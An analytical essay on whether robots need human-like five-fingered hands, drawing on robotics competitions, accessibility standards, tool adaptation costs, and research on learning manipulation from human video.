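Based on these numbers, a simple hand could probably do a lot of the work, but not necessarily the whole job. The remaining 20% of an eight-hour shift is 96 minutes. A worker who uses a grasp for only 1% of the shift, five seconds at a time, uses it nearly 60 times a day. Some rare grasps are also essential. A mechanic may spend only a few seconds starting a nut on its thread behind a pipe, but can't finish the repair without doing it.

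The share of whole jobs that a hand can complete would be a more useful figure than a count of grasps, which doesn't show whether the steps a hand can't do are spread across many jobs or concentrated in a few. Suppose a gripper can manage 99% of the steps in some line of work, and each job has 50 steps. If the impossible steps are scattered at random, the gripper can complete only about 60% of the jobs. If they are concentrated in a few unusual jobs, it can complete nearly all the others.

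Counting the grasps people use can also overstate the need for a human hand. People choose the most convenient grasp, so a machinist who uses ten grasps might manage with six. Someone with a hook would hold many of the same objects differently.

### A person at the controls of a robot

Robots controlled by a person are a closer test of what general-purpose robots need, because both hands are artificial. Mobile ALOHA, a research robot from Stanford University, has two arms, each with a two-finger gripper. With a person moving both arms, it has cooked food, done laundry and loaded a dishwasher. At least some versions of these jobs are therefore physically possible with only two-finger grippers, although the researchers chose which jobs to attempt.

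People also directed the robots in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government disaster-response contest with tasks such as turning a valve and cutting through a wall. Fabisch and colleagues report that 15 of the 25 teams used hands with three or four fingers and fewer actuators than joints. None of the other ten used a human-like hand with every joint driven separately. These choices show which hands the teams trusted in a difficult contest, but they are weaker evidence of what the hands could do, because the robots also had to get around the course and many failures had nothing to do with grasping.

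Speed is also hard to interpret, because an operator usually can't feel what the gripper is touching, may have a poor view of it, and has to work through an arm that moves differently from their own. Researchers could measure how much of the delay comes from the gripper by timing the same person doing a job with bare hands, then with a gripper held in each hand, and then with the same grippers on a robot. The difference between the first two times would mostly come from losing fingers and touch, and the rest of the delay would come from working through the robot.

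### A sixth finger

People with more fingers than usual provide evidence on the other side. Mehring, Akselrod and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented manipulation ability in humans with six-fingered hands*, studied a 17-year-old and his mother, who both have six fully developed fingers on each hand. The extra finger, between the thumb and the index finger, moves independently and can pinch against any of the others. When handling objects, the two made more complex hand movements than 13 people with five-fingered hands, at a similar speed.

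Mehring and colleagues also designed a video game with six boxes that moved up and down at different rates. The player had to press the matching key whenever a box reached a target. Over five days, the mother and son practised both with six fingers of the right hand and with five fingers of the right hand plus one of the left. They did equally well both ways, so they could do with one hand a task that normally takes two.

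This shows that an extra finger can be useful and that people can control it. But a sixth finger is bound to help in a game with six keys, and the game doesn't measure how often manual work needs six separate contacts at once. Fabisch and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that six-fingered people can tie shoelaces with one hand, but people used both hands in the shoelace task that Mehring and colleagues measured. The extra finger also has a joint at its base like a thumb's, so the study is better evidence for a second thumb than for a little finger.

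The ring and little fingers are useful when one hand has to do two things at once. *An EMG Interface for the Control of Motion and Compliance* describes a robotic finger that people wear in addition to their own. One person used the ring and little fingers to press a bottle against the robotic finger, while the thumb, index and middle fingers of the same hand unscrewed the cap. Another opened a door while carrying a heavy bag in the same hand. A robot with two arms could hold the bottle in one gripper and turn the cap with the other, so it would need the extra fingers only when its other arm was busy.

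## Do tools and buildings made for people demand a human-like hand?

A common argument for human-like robot hands is that robots will have to handle things made for people. In *Our robotic future*, the journalist Van Houten quotes Nik Noel, a vice-president at Boston Dynamics, as saying, "The world is built around humans." Popular Science applies the idea to hands, saying that five fingers would let factory robots use workers' existing tools, so companies would need fewer new ones. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* also lists tool use among the jobs that call for more than a simple gripper, especially when the tool must also suit people.

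Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Manufacturers and builders size tools, handles and controls for human hands.
2. A general-purpose robot has to use those things.
3. Only a human-like hand can use them.
4. Replacing or adapting them would cost more than building the hand.

The first step is plainly true, and the second is true of most work outside factories. The other two are much weaker. Noel's company doesn't treat the argument as a reason to copy people exactly. Its Atlas robot has fewer than five fingers on each hand, and joints that turn in ways a person's cannot.

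### Eight everyday objects

We can test the claim that only a human-like hand will do by checking what some objects require. The table gives the fewest fingers one hand would need for each object, assuming ordinary fingertips and an arm with a good wrist.

| Object | What the hand has to do | Fewest fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Lever door handle | Push down | 0 |
| Keyboard | Press one key at a time | 1 |
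| Round doorknob | Grip across about 5 cm and turn | 2 |
| Screw cap | Grip and turn while something else holds the bottle | 2 |
| Scissors | Push two loops apart and together from the inside | 2 |
| Syringe | Hold both sides of the flange and push the plunger | 3 |
| Spray bottle | Hold the neck and pull the trigger | 3 |
| Drill | Hold a heavy handle and pull the trigger | 3 |

Anything that can push can turn a lever handle. One team in the DARPA Robotics Challenge gave its robot a wooden stump for turning door handles (Sofge, *Robots Are Terrible At Driving Cars*). Another robot, Momaro, turned the handle by putting its hand underneath and then raising its whole body (*NimbRo Rescue*, 2018).

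Typing on a keyboard requires a fingertip narrow enough to press one key at a time. More fingers make typing faster. Some shortcuts use three keys at once, but most computers have a setting that lets the user press them one after another. A robot would usually do better to send the text directly to the computer.

A third finger helps when unscrewing a cap, but strength matters more. Suppose a cap 3 cm across takes 1 newton-metre to loosen, and the friction coefficient is 0.5. The fingers have to press on the rim with about 133 newtons in total, which is 67 newtons each for two fingers or 44 each for three. The four-fingered ISyHand, whose best pinch was 5.6 newtons, would be too weak to open this cap, while a strong two-finger gripper could open it.

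Whether a robot can use scissors depends mainly on the size of its fingers. A two-finger gripper can open and close scissors from inside the loops, but only if its fingers are slim enough to fit. People also use the thumb to press the blades together sideways as they cut. A gripper whose fingers move only towards and away from each other cannot do this, so loose blades may fold the paper instead of cutting it. A third finger would help stop the scissors from tipping.

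Pushing a syringe's plunger takes three fingers only because ordinary fingertips are the wrong shape. A gripper with a notch in one jaw could hold the flange with that jaw and push the plunger with the other, if it opened wide enough. Drawing liquid in is harder because the gripper has to pull the plunger out.

None of these objects requires five fingers if the robot has a second arm to help. But several require fingers of roughly human thickness, and the drill and the spray bottle require one finger to move while the others stay still.

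### Who holds the drill and who pulls the trigger

A person holds a drill with the middle, ring and little fingers wrapped around the handle and the thumb around the other side, and pulls the trigger with the index finger. *iCub3 Avatar System* (2022) reports that a drill robots had to use in a competition weighed about 2.5 kg and had a trigger that took about 15 newtons to pull. The holding fingers and palm have to support the drill's weight of about 25 newtons, stop it from tipping, and resist the twist when the bit turns a tight bolt. Pulling the trigger doesn't loosen this grip, because the index finger presses the handle into the palm.

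Unlike the narrow fingertips in the earlier drill calculation, a two-finger gripper with wide jaws can hold a drill, but it has no finger left to pull the trigger. If one jaw rests on the trigger, the drill starts whenever the gripper tightens, and the robot can stop it only by loosening its grip.

One-handed use therefore favours at least three fingers: a thumb and one finger to hold the handle, and another to pull the trigger. The ring and little fingers lengthen the grip and share the load, but one broad, strong finger could do the same. A palm shaped to cradle the handle might replace the thumb. *A Compliant, Underactuated Hand for Robust Manipulation* (2013) describes i-HY, a three-fingered research hand whose designers worked from a list of tasks that included drilling a hole. They concluded that one fingertip had to be able to squeeze and release on its own.

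A robot with five-fingered hands may not be able to use a human tool either. The humanoid robot iCub3 has such hands, but its index finger was too weak to pull the drill's trigger and too short to reach it properly. Its engineers replaced the index finger with a spare middle finger that was 5 mm longer, fitted gearboxes with four times the reduction, and tied the index and middle fingers together, which in effect left the hand with four fingers. The wrist could not hold the drill up, so the robot let it bend to its limit and supported the weight on its forearm. With these changes, iCub3 could switch on the drill.

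### Seventeen robots and one bolt

The competition was the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, whose finals took place in November 2022. Judges with less than an hour's training controlled each team's robot from another room through ten tasks. The ninth was to pick up the drill and unscrew a bolt. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (Hauser, Watson and colleagues, 2024) found that this was the hardest task. Teams had to do the tasks in order, so the final scores show which teams reached the drill, and the results allow a rough comparison of hands.

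| Type of hand | Teams | Reached the drill task | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| Three-fingered | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Parallel-jaw gripper | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Hauser and colleagues judge the drill task "almost impossible" with a parallel-jaw gripper. That fits the mechanics, but the finals didn't test it because all three teams with such grippers were eliminated earlier. One of them failed at driving around obstacles, a task that doesn't depend on the type of hand.

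Comparing three fingers with a human-like hand is more useful. Both three-fingered teams finished the whole course, as did two teams with human-like hands. The winner, NimbRo, had human-like hands and took under six minutes, while the second-placed team, Pollen Robotics, took nearly eleven with three fingers. Hauser and colleagues found no significant link between the number of fingers and any measure of success, but they analyzed only 16 teams, so they could have missed a small or moderate effect.

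Most of the task's difficulties would have arisen with any hand. The operator had to find a black trigger against a black background, lift the drill without dropping it, and line it up with the bolt. Teams that could relay forces on the robot's arm to the operator's arm scored about three tasks higher on average, although Hauser and colleagues suspect this is partly because those teams were better prepared.

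Hauser and colleagues also report that every team gave each finger at least one driven motion because of the trigger. Yet Pollen Robotics' operator opened and closed all three fingers with a single button. The fingers could yield as they closed around an object, so they could presumably settle on the handle first and pull the trigger as the grip tightened.

The other three-fingered team, from Northeastern University, started with a pincer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing*, explain that it could not hold some objects securely, so they built a gripper with three degrees of freedom. Some of their rivals used five-fingered hands with 24 degrees of freedom. They attribute their third place to a good balance between complexity and practicality. A team with a simple gripper has a reason to favor that explanation, but the result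 supports them.

### Claws at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

In June 2015, the US defence research agency, DARPA, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge. Each robot had an hour to drive a car and get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, and move a plug from one socket to another, among other tasks. Carnegie Mellon University's designers gave their robot, CHIMP, near-human size, reach, strength and dexterity so that it could work in "human-engineered environments", according to DARPA. CHIMP had three-fingered grippers and came third.

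Fabisch and colleagues report that 15 of 25 teams used simple three- or four-fingered hands. Their source, *A Century of Robotic Hands* (Piazza, Grioli and colleagues, 2019), gives the number as "more than 15". The 25 are the teams DARPA (2015) announced before the competition. According to The Robot Report, only 23 competed, and three of those completed all eight tasks. Robotiq says eight teams used its three-fingered gripper, including two of the top three.

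Robots with three-fingered hands opened an ordinary door, turned a valve and cut through a wall with a power tool made for people. This is good evidence that such work doesn't require five fingers. Nobody tried five-fingered hands, so the results don't show that they would have been worse. Sofge reports that the only robot with five-fingered hands belonged to a team that didn't finish building it in time.

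The contest also demanded less of robots' hands than its tasks suggest. According to Sofge, DARPA replaced the reciprocating saw with a drill, which nobody would normally choose for cutting a large hole in a wall. It also let teams modify the car. One team put wooden blocks in front of the accelerator, and another steered by gripping a dog toy attached to cables. CHIMP turned the steering wheel without using its grippers, by running the rubber track on its arm against the wheel. RoboSimian, which had hooks for hands, was the only robot that could drive an unmodified car, according to its team leader. Its long, flexible limbs made this possible, and its hooks later dropped the plug.

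Many robots held the drill sideways and pressed the trigger with the finger that served as a thumb, which worked but was clumsy. Others used both hands. MIT's robot needed both to switch on its drill, so when a fall broke its right arm, the team had to skip the drill task, though it did most of the others left-handed. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues had the same type of robot, and its two forearms rarely worked at the same time. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, they reported that two-handed drilling was more robust as long as both arms worked, but concluded that it was "a big mistake".

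A robot that uses a second arm in place of fingers can't do the task when either arm fails or is busy. But if both arms work, a robot can share a task between two different hands. The disaster-response robot in *Flexible Disaster Response of Tomorrow* (2019) used a human-like hand to pull the trigger of a two-handed drill and to attach a fire hose, and a simpler hand to work the wrench that tightened the hose. It drilled one of its holes about a centimetre off the mark. In earlier tests, in *Supervised Autonomous Locomotion and Manipulation for Disaster Response with a Centaur-like Robot* (2018), the robot drove a screw with a cordless screwdriver in all three attempts, working the switch with its index finger. It started with the tool already in its hand, so these attempts did not test whether it could pick the tool up.

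Robots have become much quicker since 2015, at least partly because of better software. That year, the second-placed team, from the research institute IHMC, needed close remote control to get its robot through the eight tasks in an hour. By 2026, IHMC's newer robot could open a door and walk through it automatically in tens of seconds, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026).

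### Controls that work with a closed fist

Many people can't grip well, which also weakens the argument. In a study posted on Corada, a website on accessible design, about 12% of people who used wheelchairs and similar devices had very limited grasp or none. US law already requires many buildings to suit them. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act standards, a person must be able to work a control with one hand, without tight grasping, pinching or twisting the wrist, and with no more than 5 pounds of force (about 22 newtons).

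According to the U.S. Access Board's *Guide to the ADA Accessibility Standards*, lever handles, U-shaped pulls and ordinary flip switches comply with the standards. Round doorknobs don't comply because they require a twist of the wrist, and latches that a person has to pinch don't comply either. The guide describes working a control with a closed fist as a reliable test, although the law doesn't require controls to pass it. A two-finger gripper can do everything a closed fist can, so a robot with grippers should be able to use most of the controls that comply.

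The force limit is useful to robots too. The first manipulation task in the Avatar XPRIZE was to move a large switch that needed about 30 newtons, well over the limit. The iCub3 team feared this would break their robot's hand, so they fixed a small plastic cylinder to its forearm and pushed the switch with that. By the day of the competition, the organisers had removed almost all of the switch's resistance.

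However, the rule leaves out a lot of manual work. It covers fixed controls in places such as shops, offices and public buildings, but not most private houses. It exempts parts that only maintenance staff use, which a repair robot would have to handle. It doesn't apply to things people carry, such as keys, drills, scissors and medicine bottles. Older buildings still have many round doorknobs, and according to the study on Corada's site, many drawers take a tight pinch to open.

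### Changing the tool instead of the hand

If a tool doesn't suit the robot, someone can change the tool. An engineer could bolt a drill to a bracket that the gripper holds easily and wire the trigger to the robot's computer. The engineer could also mount the drill's motor on the end of the robot's arm and leave out the handle, which is there only for human hands. A later section covers robots that swap between such tools. The argument here depends on how the cost of adapting things compares with the cost of a better hand.

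Suppose a hand with a separate trigger finger adds $3,000 to the price of a robot, and adapting a tool costs $300. A factory robot that uses two drills all year would be $2,400 cheaper with adapted drills than with that hand. If a household robot needed adapters for 30 awkward objects, they would cost $9,000, and the robot still couldn't open something new when a visitor asked. Factories can also choose their tools, keep them in known places and train the robot on those exact models. The need to use workers' tools is therefore a weak argument for five fingers in factories, though it is stronger where robots and people share tools and swap jobs during a shift.

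Homes are more expensive to adapt, though perhaps less so than they seem. A household robot could bring its own scissors, spray bottle and screwdriver, in versions that suit its hands, and the owner would hardly notice. But it would still have to use the owner's windows, taps, seat belts and childproof caps, and a robot that works in many people's homes will keep encountering new ones. Even a small difference in a familiar tool can cause trouble. Atkeson and colleagues report that the winning team in the DARPA contest had problems because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. To handle the longer bit, the team would have needed better software rather than more fingers.

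Field repair is probably the hardest case for adaptation. A repair robot can carry its own wrenches, but it has to undo whatever clips, connectors and nuts the manufacturer used, often in a machine it has never seen. The designer of a car engine leaves just enough room for a mechanic to reach a connector and squeeze its tab. A bulky gripper may not fit, and a four- or five-fingered hand 50% larger than a man's may not either. For this work, slim fingers and a small palm probably matter more than the number of fingers.

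## Does learning from human movement require a human-shaped hand?

Even if a robot's hand is good enough for a job, the robot still has to learn the job, usually from examples. There are few recordings of robots at work, but plenty of video of people using their hands. The argument for copying the human hand, even for work that three fingers could do, is that a robot can learn from more of this video if its hand is more like ours.

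Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EgoDex*, point out that skilled hand work has no internet-sized dataset like the text that language models learn from. They used a headset that tracked every joint of both hands to record 829 hours of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, such as tying shoelaces and folding laundry. *EgoScale*, a larger project described below, predicts that learning from people will work better as robot hands become more human-like. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* calls human size "ideal for video learning".

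Human examples are also cheaper to collect than robot ones. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) gives rough Chinese prices of 500 to 1,000 yuan for an hour of teleoperated robot data and 100 to 200 yuan for an hour of video from a head-mounted camera. People also work faster with their own hands. In *ImMimic* (Liu, Shin and colleagues, 2025), they moved a cube to a target about 5.4 times a minute by hand, but only 1.2 to 1.5 times a minute through a robot. Together, these figures make a human example of that task nearly 20 times cheaper than a robot one. In UniDex, a project Pei reviews, two human demonstrations were worth about one robot demonstration, which would still leave human data roughly ten times cheaper for the same benefit.

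Pei divides the embodiment gap, the differences between a person and a robot, into five parts: shape, the meaning of the robot's commands, what its cameras and touch sensors pick up, its forces and friction, and its timing. Adding a fifth finger reduces only part of the difference in shape and leaves the other four differences unchanged.

### From a film of a hand to joint commands

Retargeting begins with software that finds the hand in each video frame and estimates the 3D positions of 21 points, one at the wrist and four along each finger. A sensor glove can supply similar points, even when an object hides the fingers from the camera.

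An engineer then chooses which features of the hand's pose the robot should copy. Joint angles are a poor choice if the robot's fingers differ in length from the person's, because the same angles would put the fingertips in different places. A common alternative is to copy vectors, such as the distance and direction from the tip of the thumb to the tip of each other finger. These capture a pinch well, because the distance between two fingertips shrinks to the width of the object between them.

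Finally, a computer searches for the robot joint angles that reproduce the arrows as closely as possible. It minimises this sum:

Σ wᵢ ‖α vᵢ − fᵢ(q)‖² + β ‖q − q₀‖²

Here vᵢ is one of the human arrows, and fᵢ(q) is the matching robot arrow when the joints are at angles q. The number α scales the human hand to the robot's size, and the weight wᵢ sets how much each arrow matters. The last term penalises large changes from the previous frame's angles, q₀, so that the fingers don't jerk, and β sets the strength of that penalty. The angles must also stay within each joint's limits. Liu and colleagues use a version with equal weights and solve it in under 10 milliseconds per frame, fast enough for live control.

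Suppose the robot has no little finger. In one frame, the person's thumb tip is 60 mm from the ring fingertip and 80 mm from the little fingertip. For simplicity, assume that both fingertips lie in the same direction from the thumb, that the robot hand is human-sized (α = 1), and that a single joint sets the gap between its thumb and its last finger.

The engineer can delete the little finger's arrow, which makes the target gap 60 mm. Or she can match the robot's last finger to both human fingers. The computer then minimises (60 − x)² + (80 − x)², which gives a compromise of 70 mm. The smoothness term slows the movement down. If the gap was 75 mm in the previous frame, each degree of rotation changes it by 1 mm, and β is 0.5, then a robot with a 60 mm target moves to 65 mm in this frame and covers the rest in later ones.

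Which choice is better depends on the grasp. If the person pinches a 20 mm nut between thumb and ring finger while the little finger sticks out 70 mm away, the compromise is a gap of 45 mm, so the robot never touches the nut. Deleting the little finger's arrow lets the robot copy the pinch exactly. But when someone grips a hammer, the little finger does some of the holding, and deleting its arrow loses that information. *HRDexDB* (2026), a collection of matched human and robot grasps, includes a baseline that assigns the contact points of both the ring and little fingers to the last finger of the four-fingered Allegro hand.

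A difference in size can cause more trouble than a missing finger, because it affects every arrow. Suppose a robot hand is 50% larger than the person's and the engineer sets α to 1.5 to match. When the person pinches the 20 mm nut, the robot leaves a 30 mm gap between its fingertips and fails to grip it. Setting α to 1 fixes the pinch, but the robot's long fingers then fold awkwardly to copy an open hand. Engineers can switch between the two settings as the fingers close, but they don't need to with a human-sized hand.

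### What the conversion leaves out

Video doesn't show how much force a hand applies. A hand resting on a jar looks much like one gripping it tightly, so a robot that puts its fingertips exactly where the person's were may touch the jar without holding it. The robot has to learn how much force to use from touch sensors, robot demonstrations or practice in simulation.

Retargeting also ignores what the hand is made of, so a hard robot fingertip may let an object turn where a person's soft one held it still. In one comparison in *HRDexDB*, a robot failed to pick up an object when it placed its fingers where a person had. It picked up the same object after software moved those contact points to suit the robot's hand.

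Thumbs are often a problem because their length and position determine which pinches are possible. When Liu and colleagues tested the five-fingered Ability hand, its short thumb let the index finger bump a hammer and turn it the wrong way. The Allegro hand's fingers are much thicker than a person's (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Developments and Challenges towards Dexterous and Embodied Robotic Manipulation*). The Shadow hand's fingers are about as slender as ours, but the large motor box behind them restricts where the arm can put the hand.

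A two-fingered robot hand can follow human fingertips more closely than a five-fingered one. *Generating Robot Hands from Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes software that designed a hand from more than four million frames of people handling household objects. The hand had only a thumb and an index finger, with six motors, and could follow the human thumb and index fingertips with an average error of 0.24 mm. The error was 2.84 mm for a two-fingered design with five motors, 7.40 mm for the commercial XHand, and 31.17 mm for the five-fingered Inspire hand.

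This comparison favours the new hand, because the software shaped it to fit the same recordings and the measurement ignored the other three fingers. It also measured only position, so it doesn't show which hand would hold an object best. It still shows that a five-fingered robot hand can be worse at copying the movement of two human fingers than a hand with only two.

Newer software depends less on an exact match between the human and robot hands. Pei describes a shift from copying the human hand to using it as a starting point and searching for contacts that suit the robot. One such method, TopoRetarget, raised success at spinning a pen from 46.9% to 87.5%. *Demo2Skill* (2026) reports that the same human recordings produced a success rate of 83.3% on each of three robot hands. But all three closely resemble the human hand, with 20 or 22 degrees of freedom, so the result doesn't show what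 would happen with fewer fingers.

### Twenty thousand hours of hands

Nvidia's *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest detailed experiment on many-jointed hands. It trained a policy on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, covering more than 6,000 tasks in homes, shops and workshops. Software estimated the hand positions, often inaccurately, and retargeted them to the Sharpa Wave, a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom. The 829 hours from *EgoDex* had more precise finger tracking.

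The researchers then added a much smaller set of matched recordings, in which people and the robot did similar tasks at similar tables, with cameras in the same places. This set had about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data across 344 tasks. Finally, they trained the policy on each test task with 100 teleoperated demonstrations, or 20 for rolling up a shirt.

The other four tests were to separate one card from a deck and file it by colour, move fruit with tongs, unscrew bottle caps, and transfer liquid with a syringe. These tasks require more finger dexterity than most robot demonstrations. Across the five tasks, the full training recipe raised the average success rate by 54% over a policy trained only on demonstrations of the test task. On most tasks, film alone helped more than the matched recordings alone.

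Zheng and colleagues also varied the amount of film, this time without the matched recordings. The robot's average score, which included credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 out of 1 with 1,000 hours of film to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. That is a gain of about 0.09 for each doubling, with no sign of levelling off. The gains must eventually slow, because three more doublings at that rate would bring the score to nearly 1.

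The policy's error in predicting human hand movements also fell steadily. The published formula for this error is 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D), where D is the number of hours of film. The formula gives an impossible negative error beyond about 3,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. If so, the error fell from 0.024 to about 0.015 as the amount of film increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours.

Most strikingly, the robot learned new tasks with very few robot demonstrations. Given one robot demonstration and 100 matched human ones, it folded a shirt successfully 88% of the time. Given the same numbers for each of three water bottles, it unscrewed them 55% of the time. Policies failed if their earlier training lacked either the film or the matched recordings. Robot data still mattered, but the film greatly reduced the amount needed.

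Some of the benefit clearly came from the fingers. When Zheng and colleagues kept only the wrist motion from the film, the policy did badly on all the tasks, holding tools too loosely or closing the hand too early. Training on fingertip positions worked better but inconsistently, because small errors could lead to impossible joint positions. Training on retargeted joint angles gave the most consistent results. These results are probably the best evidence for the data argument, since a robot without comparable fingers can't copy much of the finger movement.

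But the same film also helped a robot with three-fingered hands. The researchers added some recordings of a Unitree G1 humanoid, whose hands have seven DoF, to the matched set and tested the robot on putting a pen in a bin and plates in a rack. The success rate on both tasks was more than 30 percentage points higher than without the human film, even though the film's finger movements had been converted for a hand with 22 DoF. These tasks required less finger dexterity than dealing cards or using a syringe, so the result doesn't show that a three-fingered hand benefits as much from the film as a five-fingered one.

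### How plentiful is the useful film?

The data argument also depends on large amounts of suitable video already existing, which is only partly true. Pei reports that in Liber-0, a commercial project, 10,000 hours of glove recordings were more useful than 2 million hours of human video from the web. When 100 people wore the gloves instead of one, with the same total number of demonstrations, the score from glove data alone rose from 12.7 to 40.1.

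*LaST-HD* (2026) reports a smaller comparison of the same kind. A robot scored 73% with 60 human demonstrations recorded with a glove and 63% with 60 filmed with bare hands. It scored 60% with 12 robot demonstrations, which took as long to collect as the 60 human ones.

If the best human data have to be collected on purpose, the large amount of video on the internet gives a human-shaped hand less of a head start. Instead of paying people to wear gloves, a company could pay them to work with hand-held grippers that record their own movements, which would produce data that fit a two-finger robot almost exactly. The human-shaped hand keeps an advantage when the data come from people doing their usual work, because they can put on a camera or gloves, while a gripper would slow them down.

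### Steering a hand and steering a gripper

Even *EgoScale* needed teleoperated demonstrations, so it matters how well people can control each kind of hand. A human-shaped hand might be easier to control because it can copy the operator's finger movements. Liu and colleagues tested this with four end effectors on the same robot arm, using a camera to track the operator's hand. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

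| Task | Rigid two-finger gripper | Flexible two-finger gripper | Allegro (four fingers) | Ability (five fingers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a cube | 82% | 83% | 70% | 68% |
| Push a cube | 88% | 88% | 86% | 91% |
| Strike with a hammer | 48% | 52% | 4% | 22% |
| Flip a bagel with a spatula | 28% | 46% | 32% | 45% |

The five-fingered hand was slightly better at pushing, which needs no grip, but much worse than either gripper at using a hammer. Operators using the Allegro hand completed about one good hammer demonstration every eight minutes. People using their bare hands succeeded in nearly every attempt and were several times faster.

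These tasks don't require the fingers to move an object within the hand, so any advantage of having many joints would be hard to see. Both hands also had physical handicaps. The Allegro is bulky and struggled to hold the heavy hammer, and the Ability hand has the short thumb. Still, the experiment contradicts the idea that a robot hand is easy to control just because it resembles a human one. With better equipment, people can control a complex hand well. Zheng and colleagues' operators, wearing gloves and wrist trackers, recorded 100 demonstrations of the syringe task on a hand with 22 DoF.

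Teleoperation also hides part of the embodiment gap. Liu and colleagues note that operators watch the robot and change how they move until it does what they want. A person filmed at home makes no such corrections, so a robot hand that an experienced operator controls well may still be poorly suited to learning from video of people.

### Human film also helps grippers

Robots with two-finger grippers can also learn from videos of people, which is the strongest reply to the data argument. *EgoMimic* (2024) was an early demonstration. A policy trained on two hours of robot data and one hour of human data scored 128 points on a task of repeatedly moving objects, while an older method with three hours of robot data scored 74. The new method also beat the older one when both had only two hours of robot data, so part of the difference came from the method itself.

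The company Physical Intelligence later tried this with a much larger policy. For *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues filmed three to five hours of people doing each of four tasks. The footage for each task showed something that task's robot data lacked, such as a new kitchen or eggs being sorted by colour.

| Task | Score with robot data only | Score with human film added |
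|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack in a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table of new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The average over all four tasks rose by a factor of about 1.6. Physical Intelligence describes the improvement as roughly twofold, which is right for the spice rack and the dresser.

The gains from film of people depended on how varied the policy's earlier training had been. Kareer and colleagues found that the film didn't help a policy with no earlier robot training, or one trained on only a quarter of the usual variety of scenes and tasks. It helped with three-quarters or more, and helped most when the earlier training included other types of robot. They also found that a well-trained policy represents human and robot scenes in similar ways, while a poorly trained one represents them differently. If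 this continues, the case for a human-shaped hand will weaken as policies improve, because software will make up for more of the difference between people and robots.

Video of people was nearly as useful as new recordings from the robot itself for the egg and dresser tasks, but much less useful for clearing the table. On that task, 400 demonstrations from a different robot arm helped about as much as the video of people.

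However, the gripper learned from people mostly where to move and what to do next. Kareer and colleagues treated part of the palm and two fingers as if they were the end of the robot's arm. It is hard to judge from film how open a person's hand is while it handles an object, so the robot learned when to open and close its gripper only from robot data. This approach is enough for tidying a spice rack, but it leaves out the information that *EgoScale*'s policy needed for cards and tongs.

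A study across several laboratories had similar results with both grippers and hands. In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) collected 1,362 hours of human data and used part of it to train two robots with parallel-jaw grippers and one with five-fingered Inspire hands. Human data improved scores by up to 30%, but one gripper robot became worse at loading a grocery bag, although the other gripper robot improved. The researchers suspect that the first robot's physical limits had forced its operators to do the task differently from how people do it by hand, so it learned the wrong method from the human examples.

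They also found that, to be useful, film had to include some recordings that matched the robot's own task and surroundings. Eight hours of varied film did little by itself, but even two hours of varied film became useful when combined with two hours of matched film. This was true for both grippers and hands, so the need for matched film does not depend on the number of fingers.

### How fast does the benefit fall with fewer fingers?

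Robot hands with three or four fingers can learn from human movement. Besides the three-fingered humanoid in *EgoScale*, Pei cites VIDEOMANIP, which trained the four-fingered LEAP hand from ordinary video and succeeded in about 63% of attempts over seven real tasks. Robot hands can also learn from demonstrations recorded with quite different robot hands. *PCHands* (2025) recorded demonstrations in simulation with two-, three- and four-fingered hands, then used each set to train all three hands. Success rates were high when the same hand was used for demonstrations and training, but demonstrations from a different hand still worked better than none, especially for training the four-fingered hand.

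Liu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring this directly. For each of four end effectors, they used 5 robot demonstrations and 100 human videos per task. The table shows successes out of ten attempts, first with the robot data alone and then with the videos added.

| End effector | Pick and place | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid two-finger gripper | 4 → 10 | 0 → 4 |
| Flexible two-finger gripper | 10 → 10 | 6 → 7 |
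| Allegro (four fingers) | 0 → 10 | 10 → 10 |
| Ability (five fingers) | 8 → 10 | 10 → 10 |

The flexible gripper gained the least and the five-fingered hand the next least, partly because both were already doing well. Four of the eight comparisons started at or near a perfect score, so they had little room to improve. On the harder tasks, the shape of the hand caused problems that learning from film did not fix. The Ability hand never succeeded with the hammer, and the Allegro was too large to hold the spatula firmly.

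Liu and colleagues also measured how far each robot's movements were from the retargeted human ones. The average distance was 0.065 and 0.066 for the two grippers, 0.075 for the Ability hand and 0.078 for the Allegro. The researchers conclude that a more human-like hand doesn't necessarily learn better from people, and suggest that the arm and how the hand is mounted also matter. But their measure uses the position and orientation of the whole hand and leaves out the fingers, so it can show that an arm with a gripper follows a person's wrist more closely, but not that the gripper copies the person's grasp better.

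Hands with many joints may also need videos of people more than grippers do. Li and colleagues explain that each extra joint adds movements a policy has to search through, and each extra contact makes the physics harder to predict. In the pick-and-place test, the flexible gripper succeeded every time with five robot demonstrations, while the Allegro hand failed every time until it had the human videos. Some of the human data that a human-like hand can use therefore only makes up for its greater need for data.

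Other parts of the robot can matter as much as the hand. Liber-0, the glove-recording project, compared a conventional arm with a robot with a more human-like wrist and with chest and wrist cameras placed to match the human recordings. With the same glove data, the more human-like robot scored 28.3 points higher on average. Pei presents this as evidence that human-likeness makes human data more valuable, but the robot's likeness was in its wrist and cameras.

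Nobody seems to have measured how the benefit of learning from human movement changes as fingers are removed from otherwise identical hands. Punamiya and colleagues list the comparison between grippers and hands as future work. A laboratory could test the effect of removing fingers by locking the little finger of a hand like the Sharpa Wave, then the ring finger as well, and training a new policy on the same footage each time. The hand's size, the arm and the cameras would stay the same.

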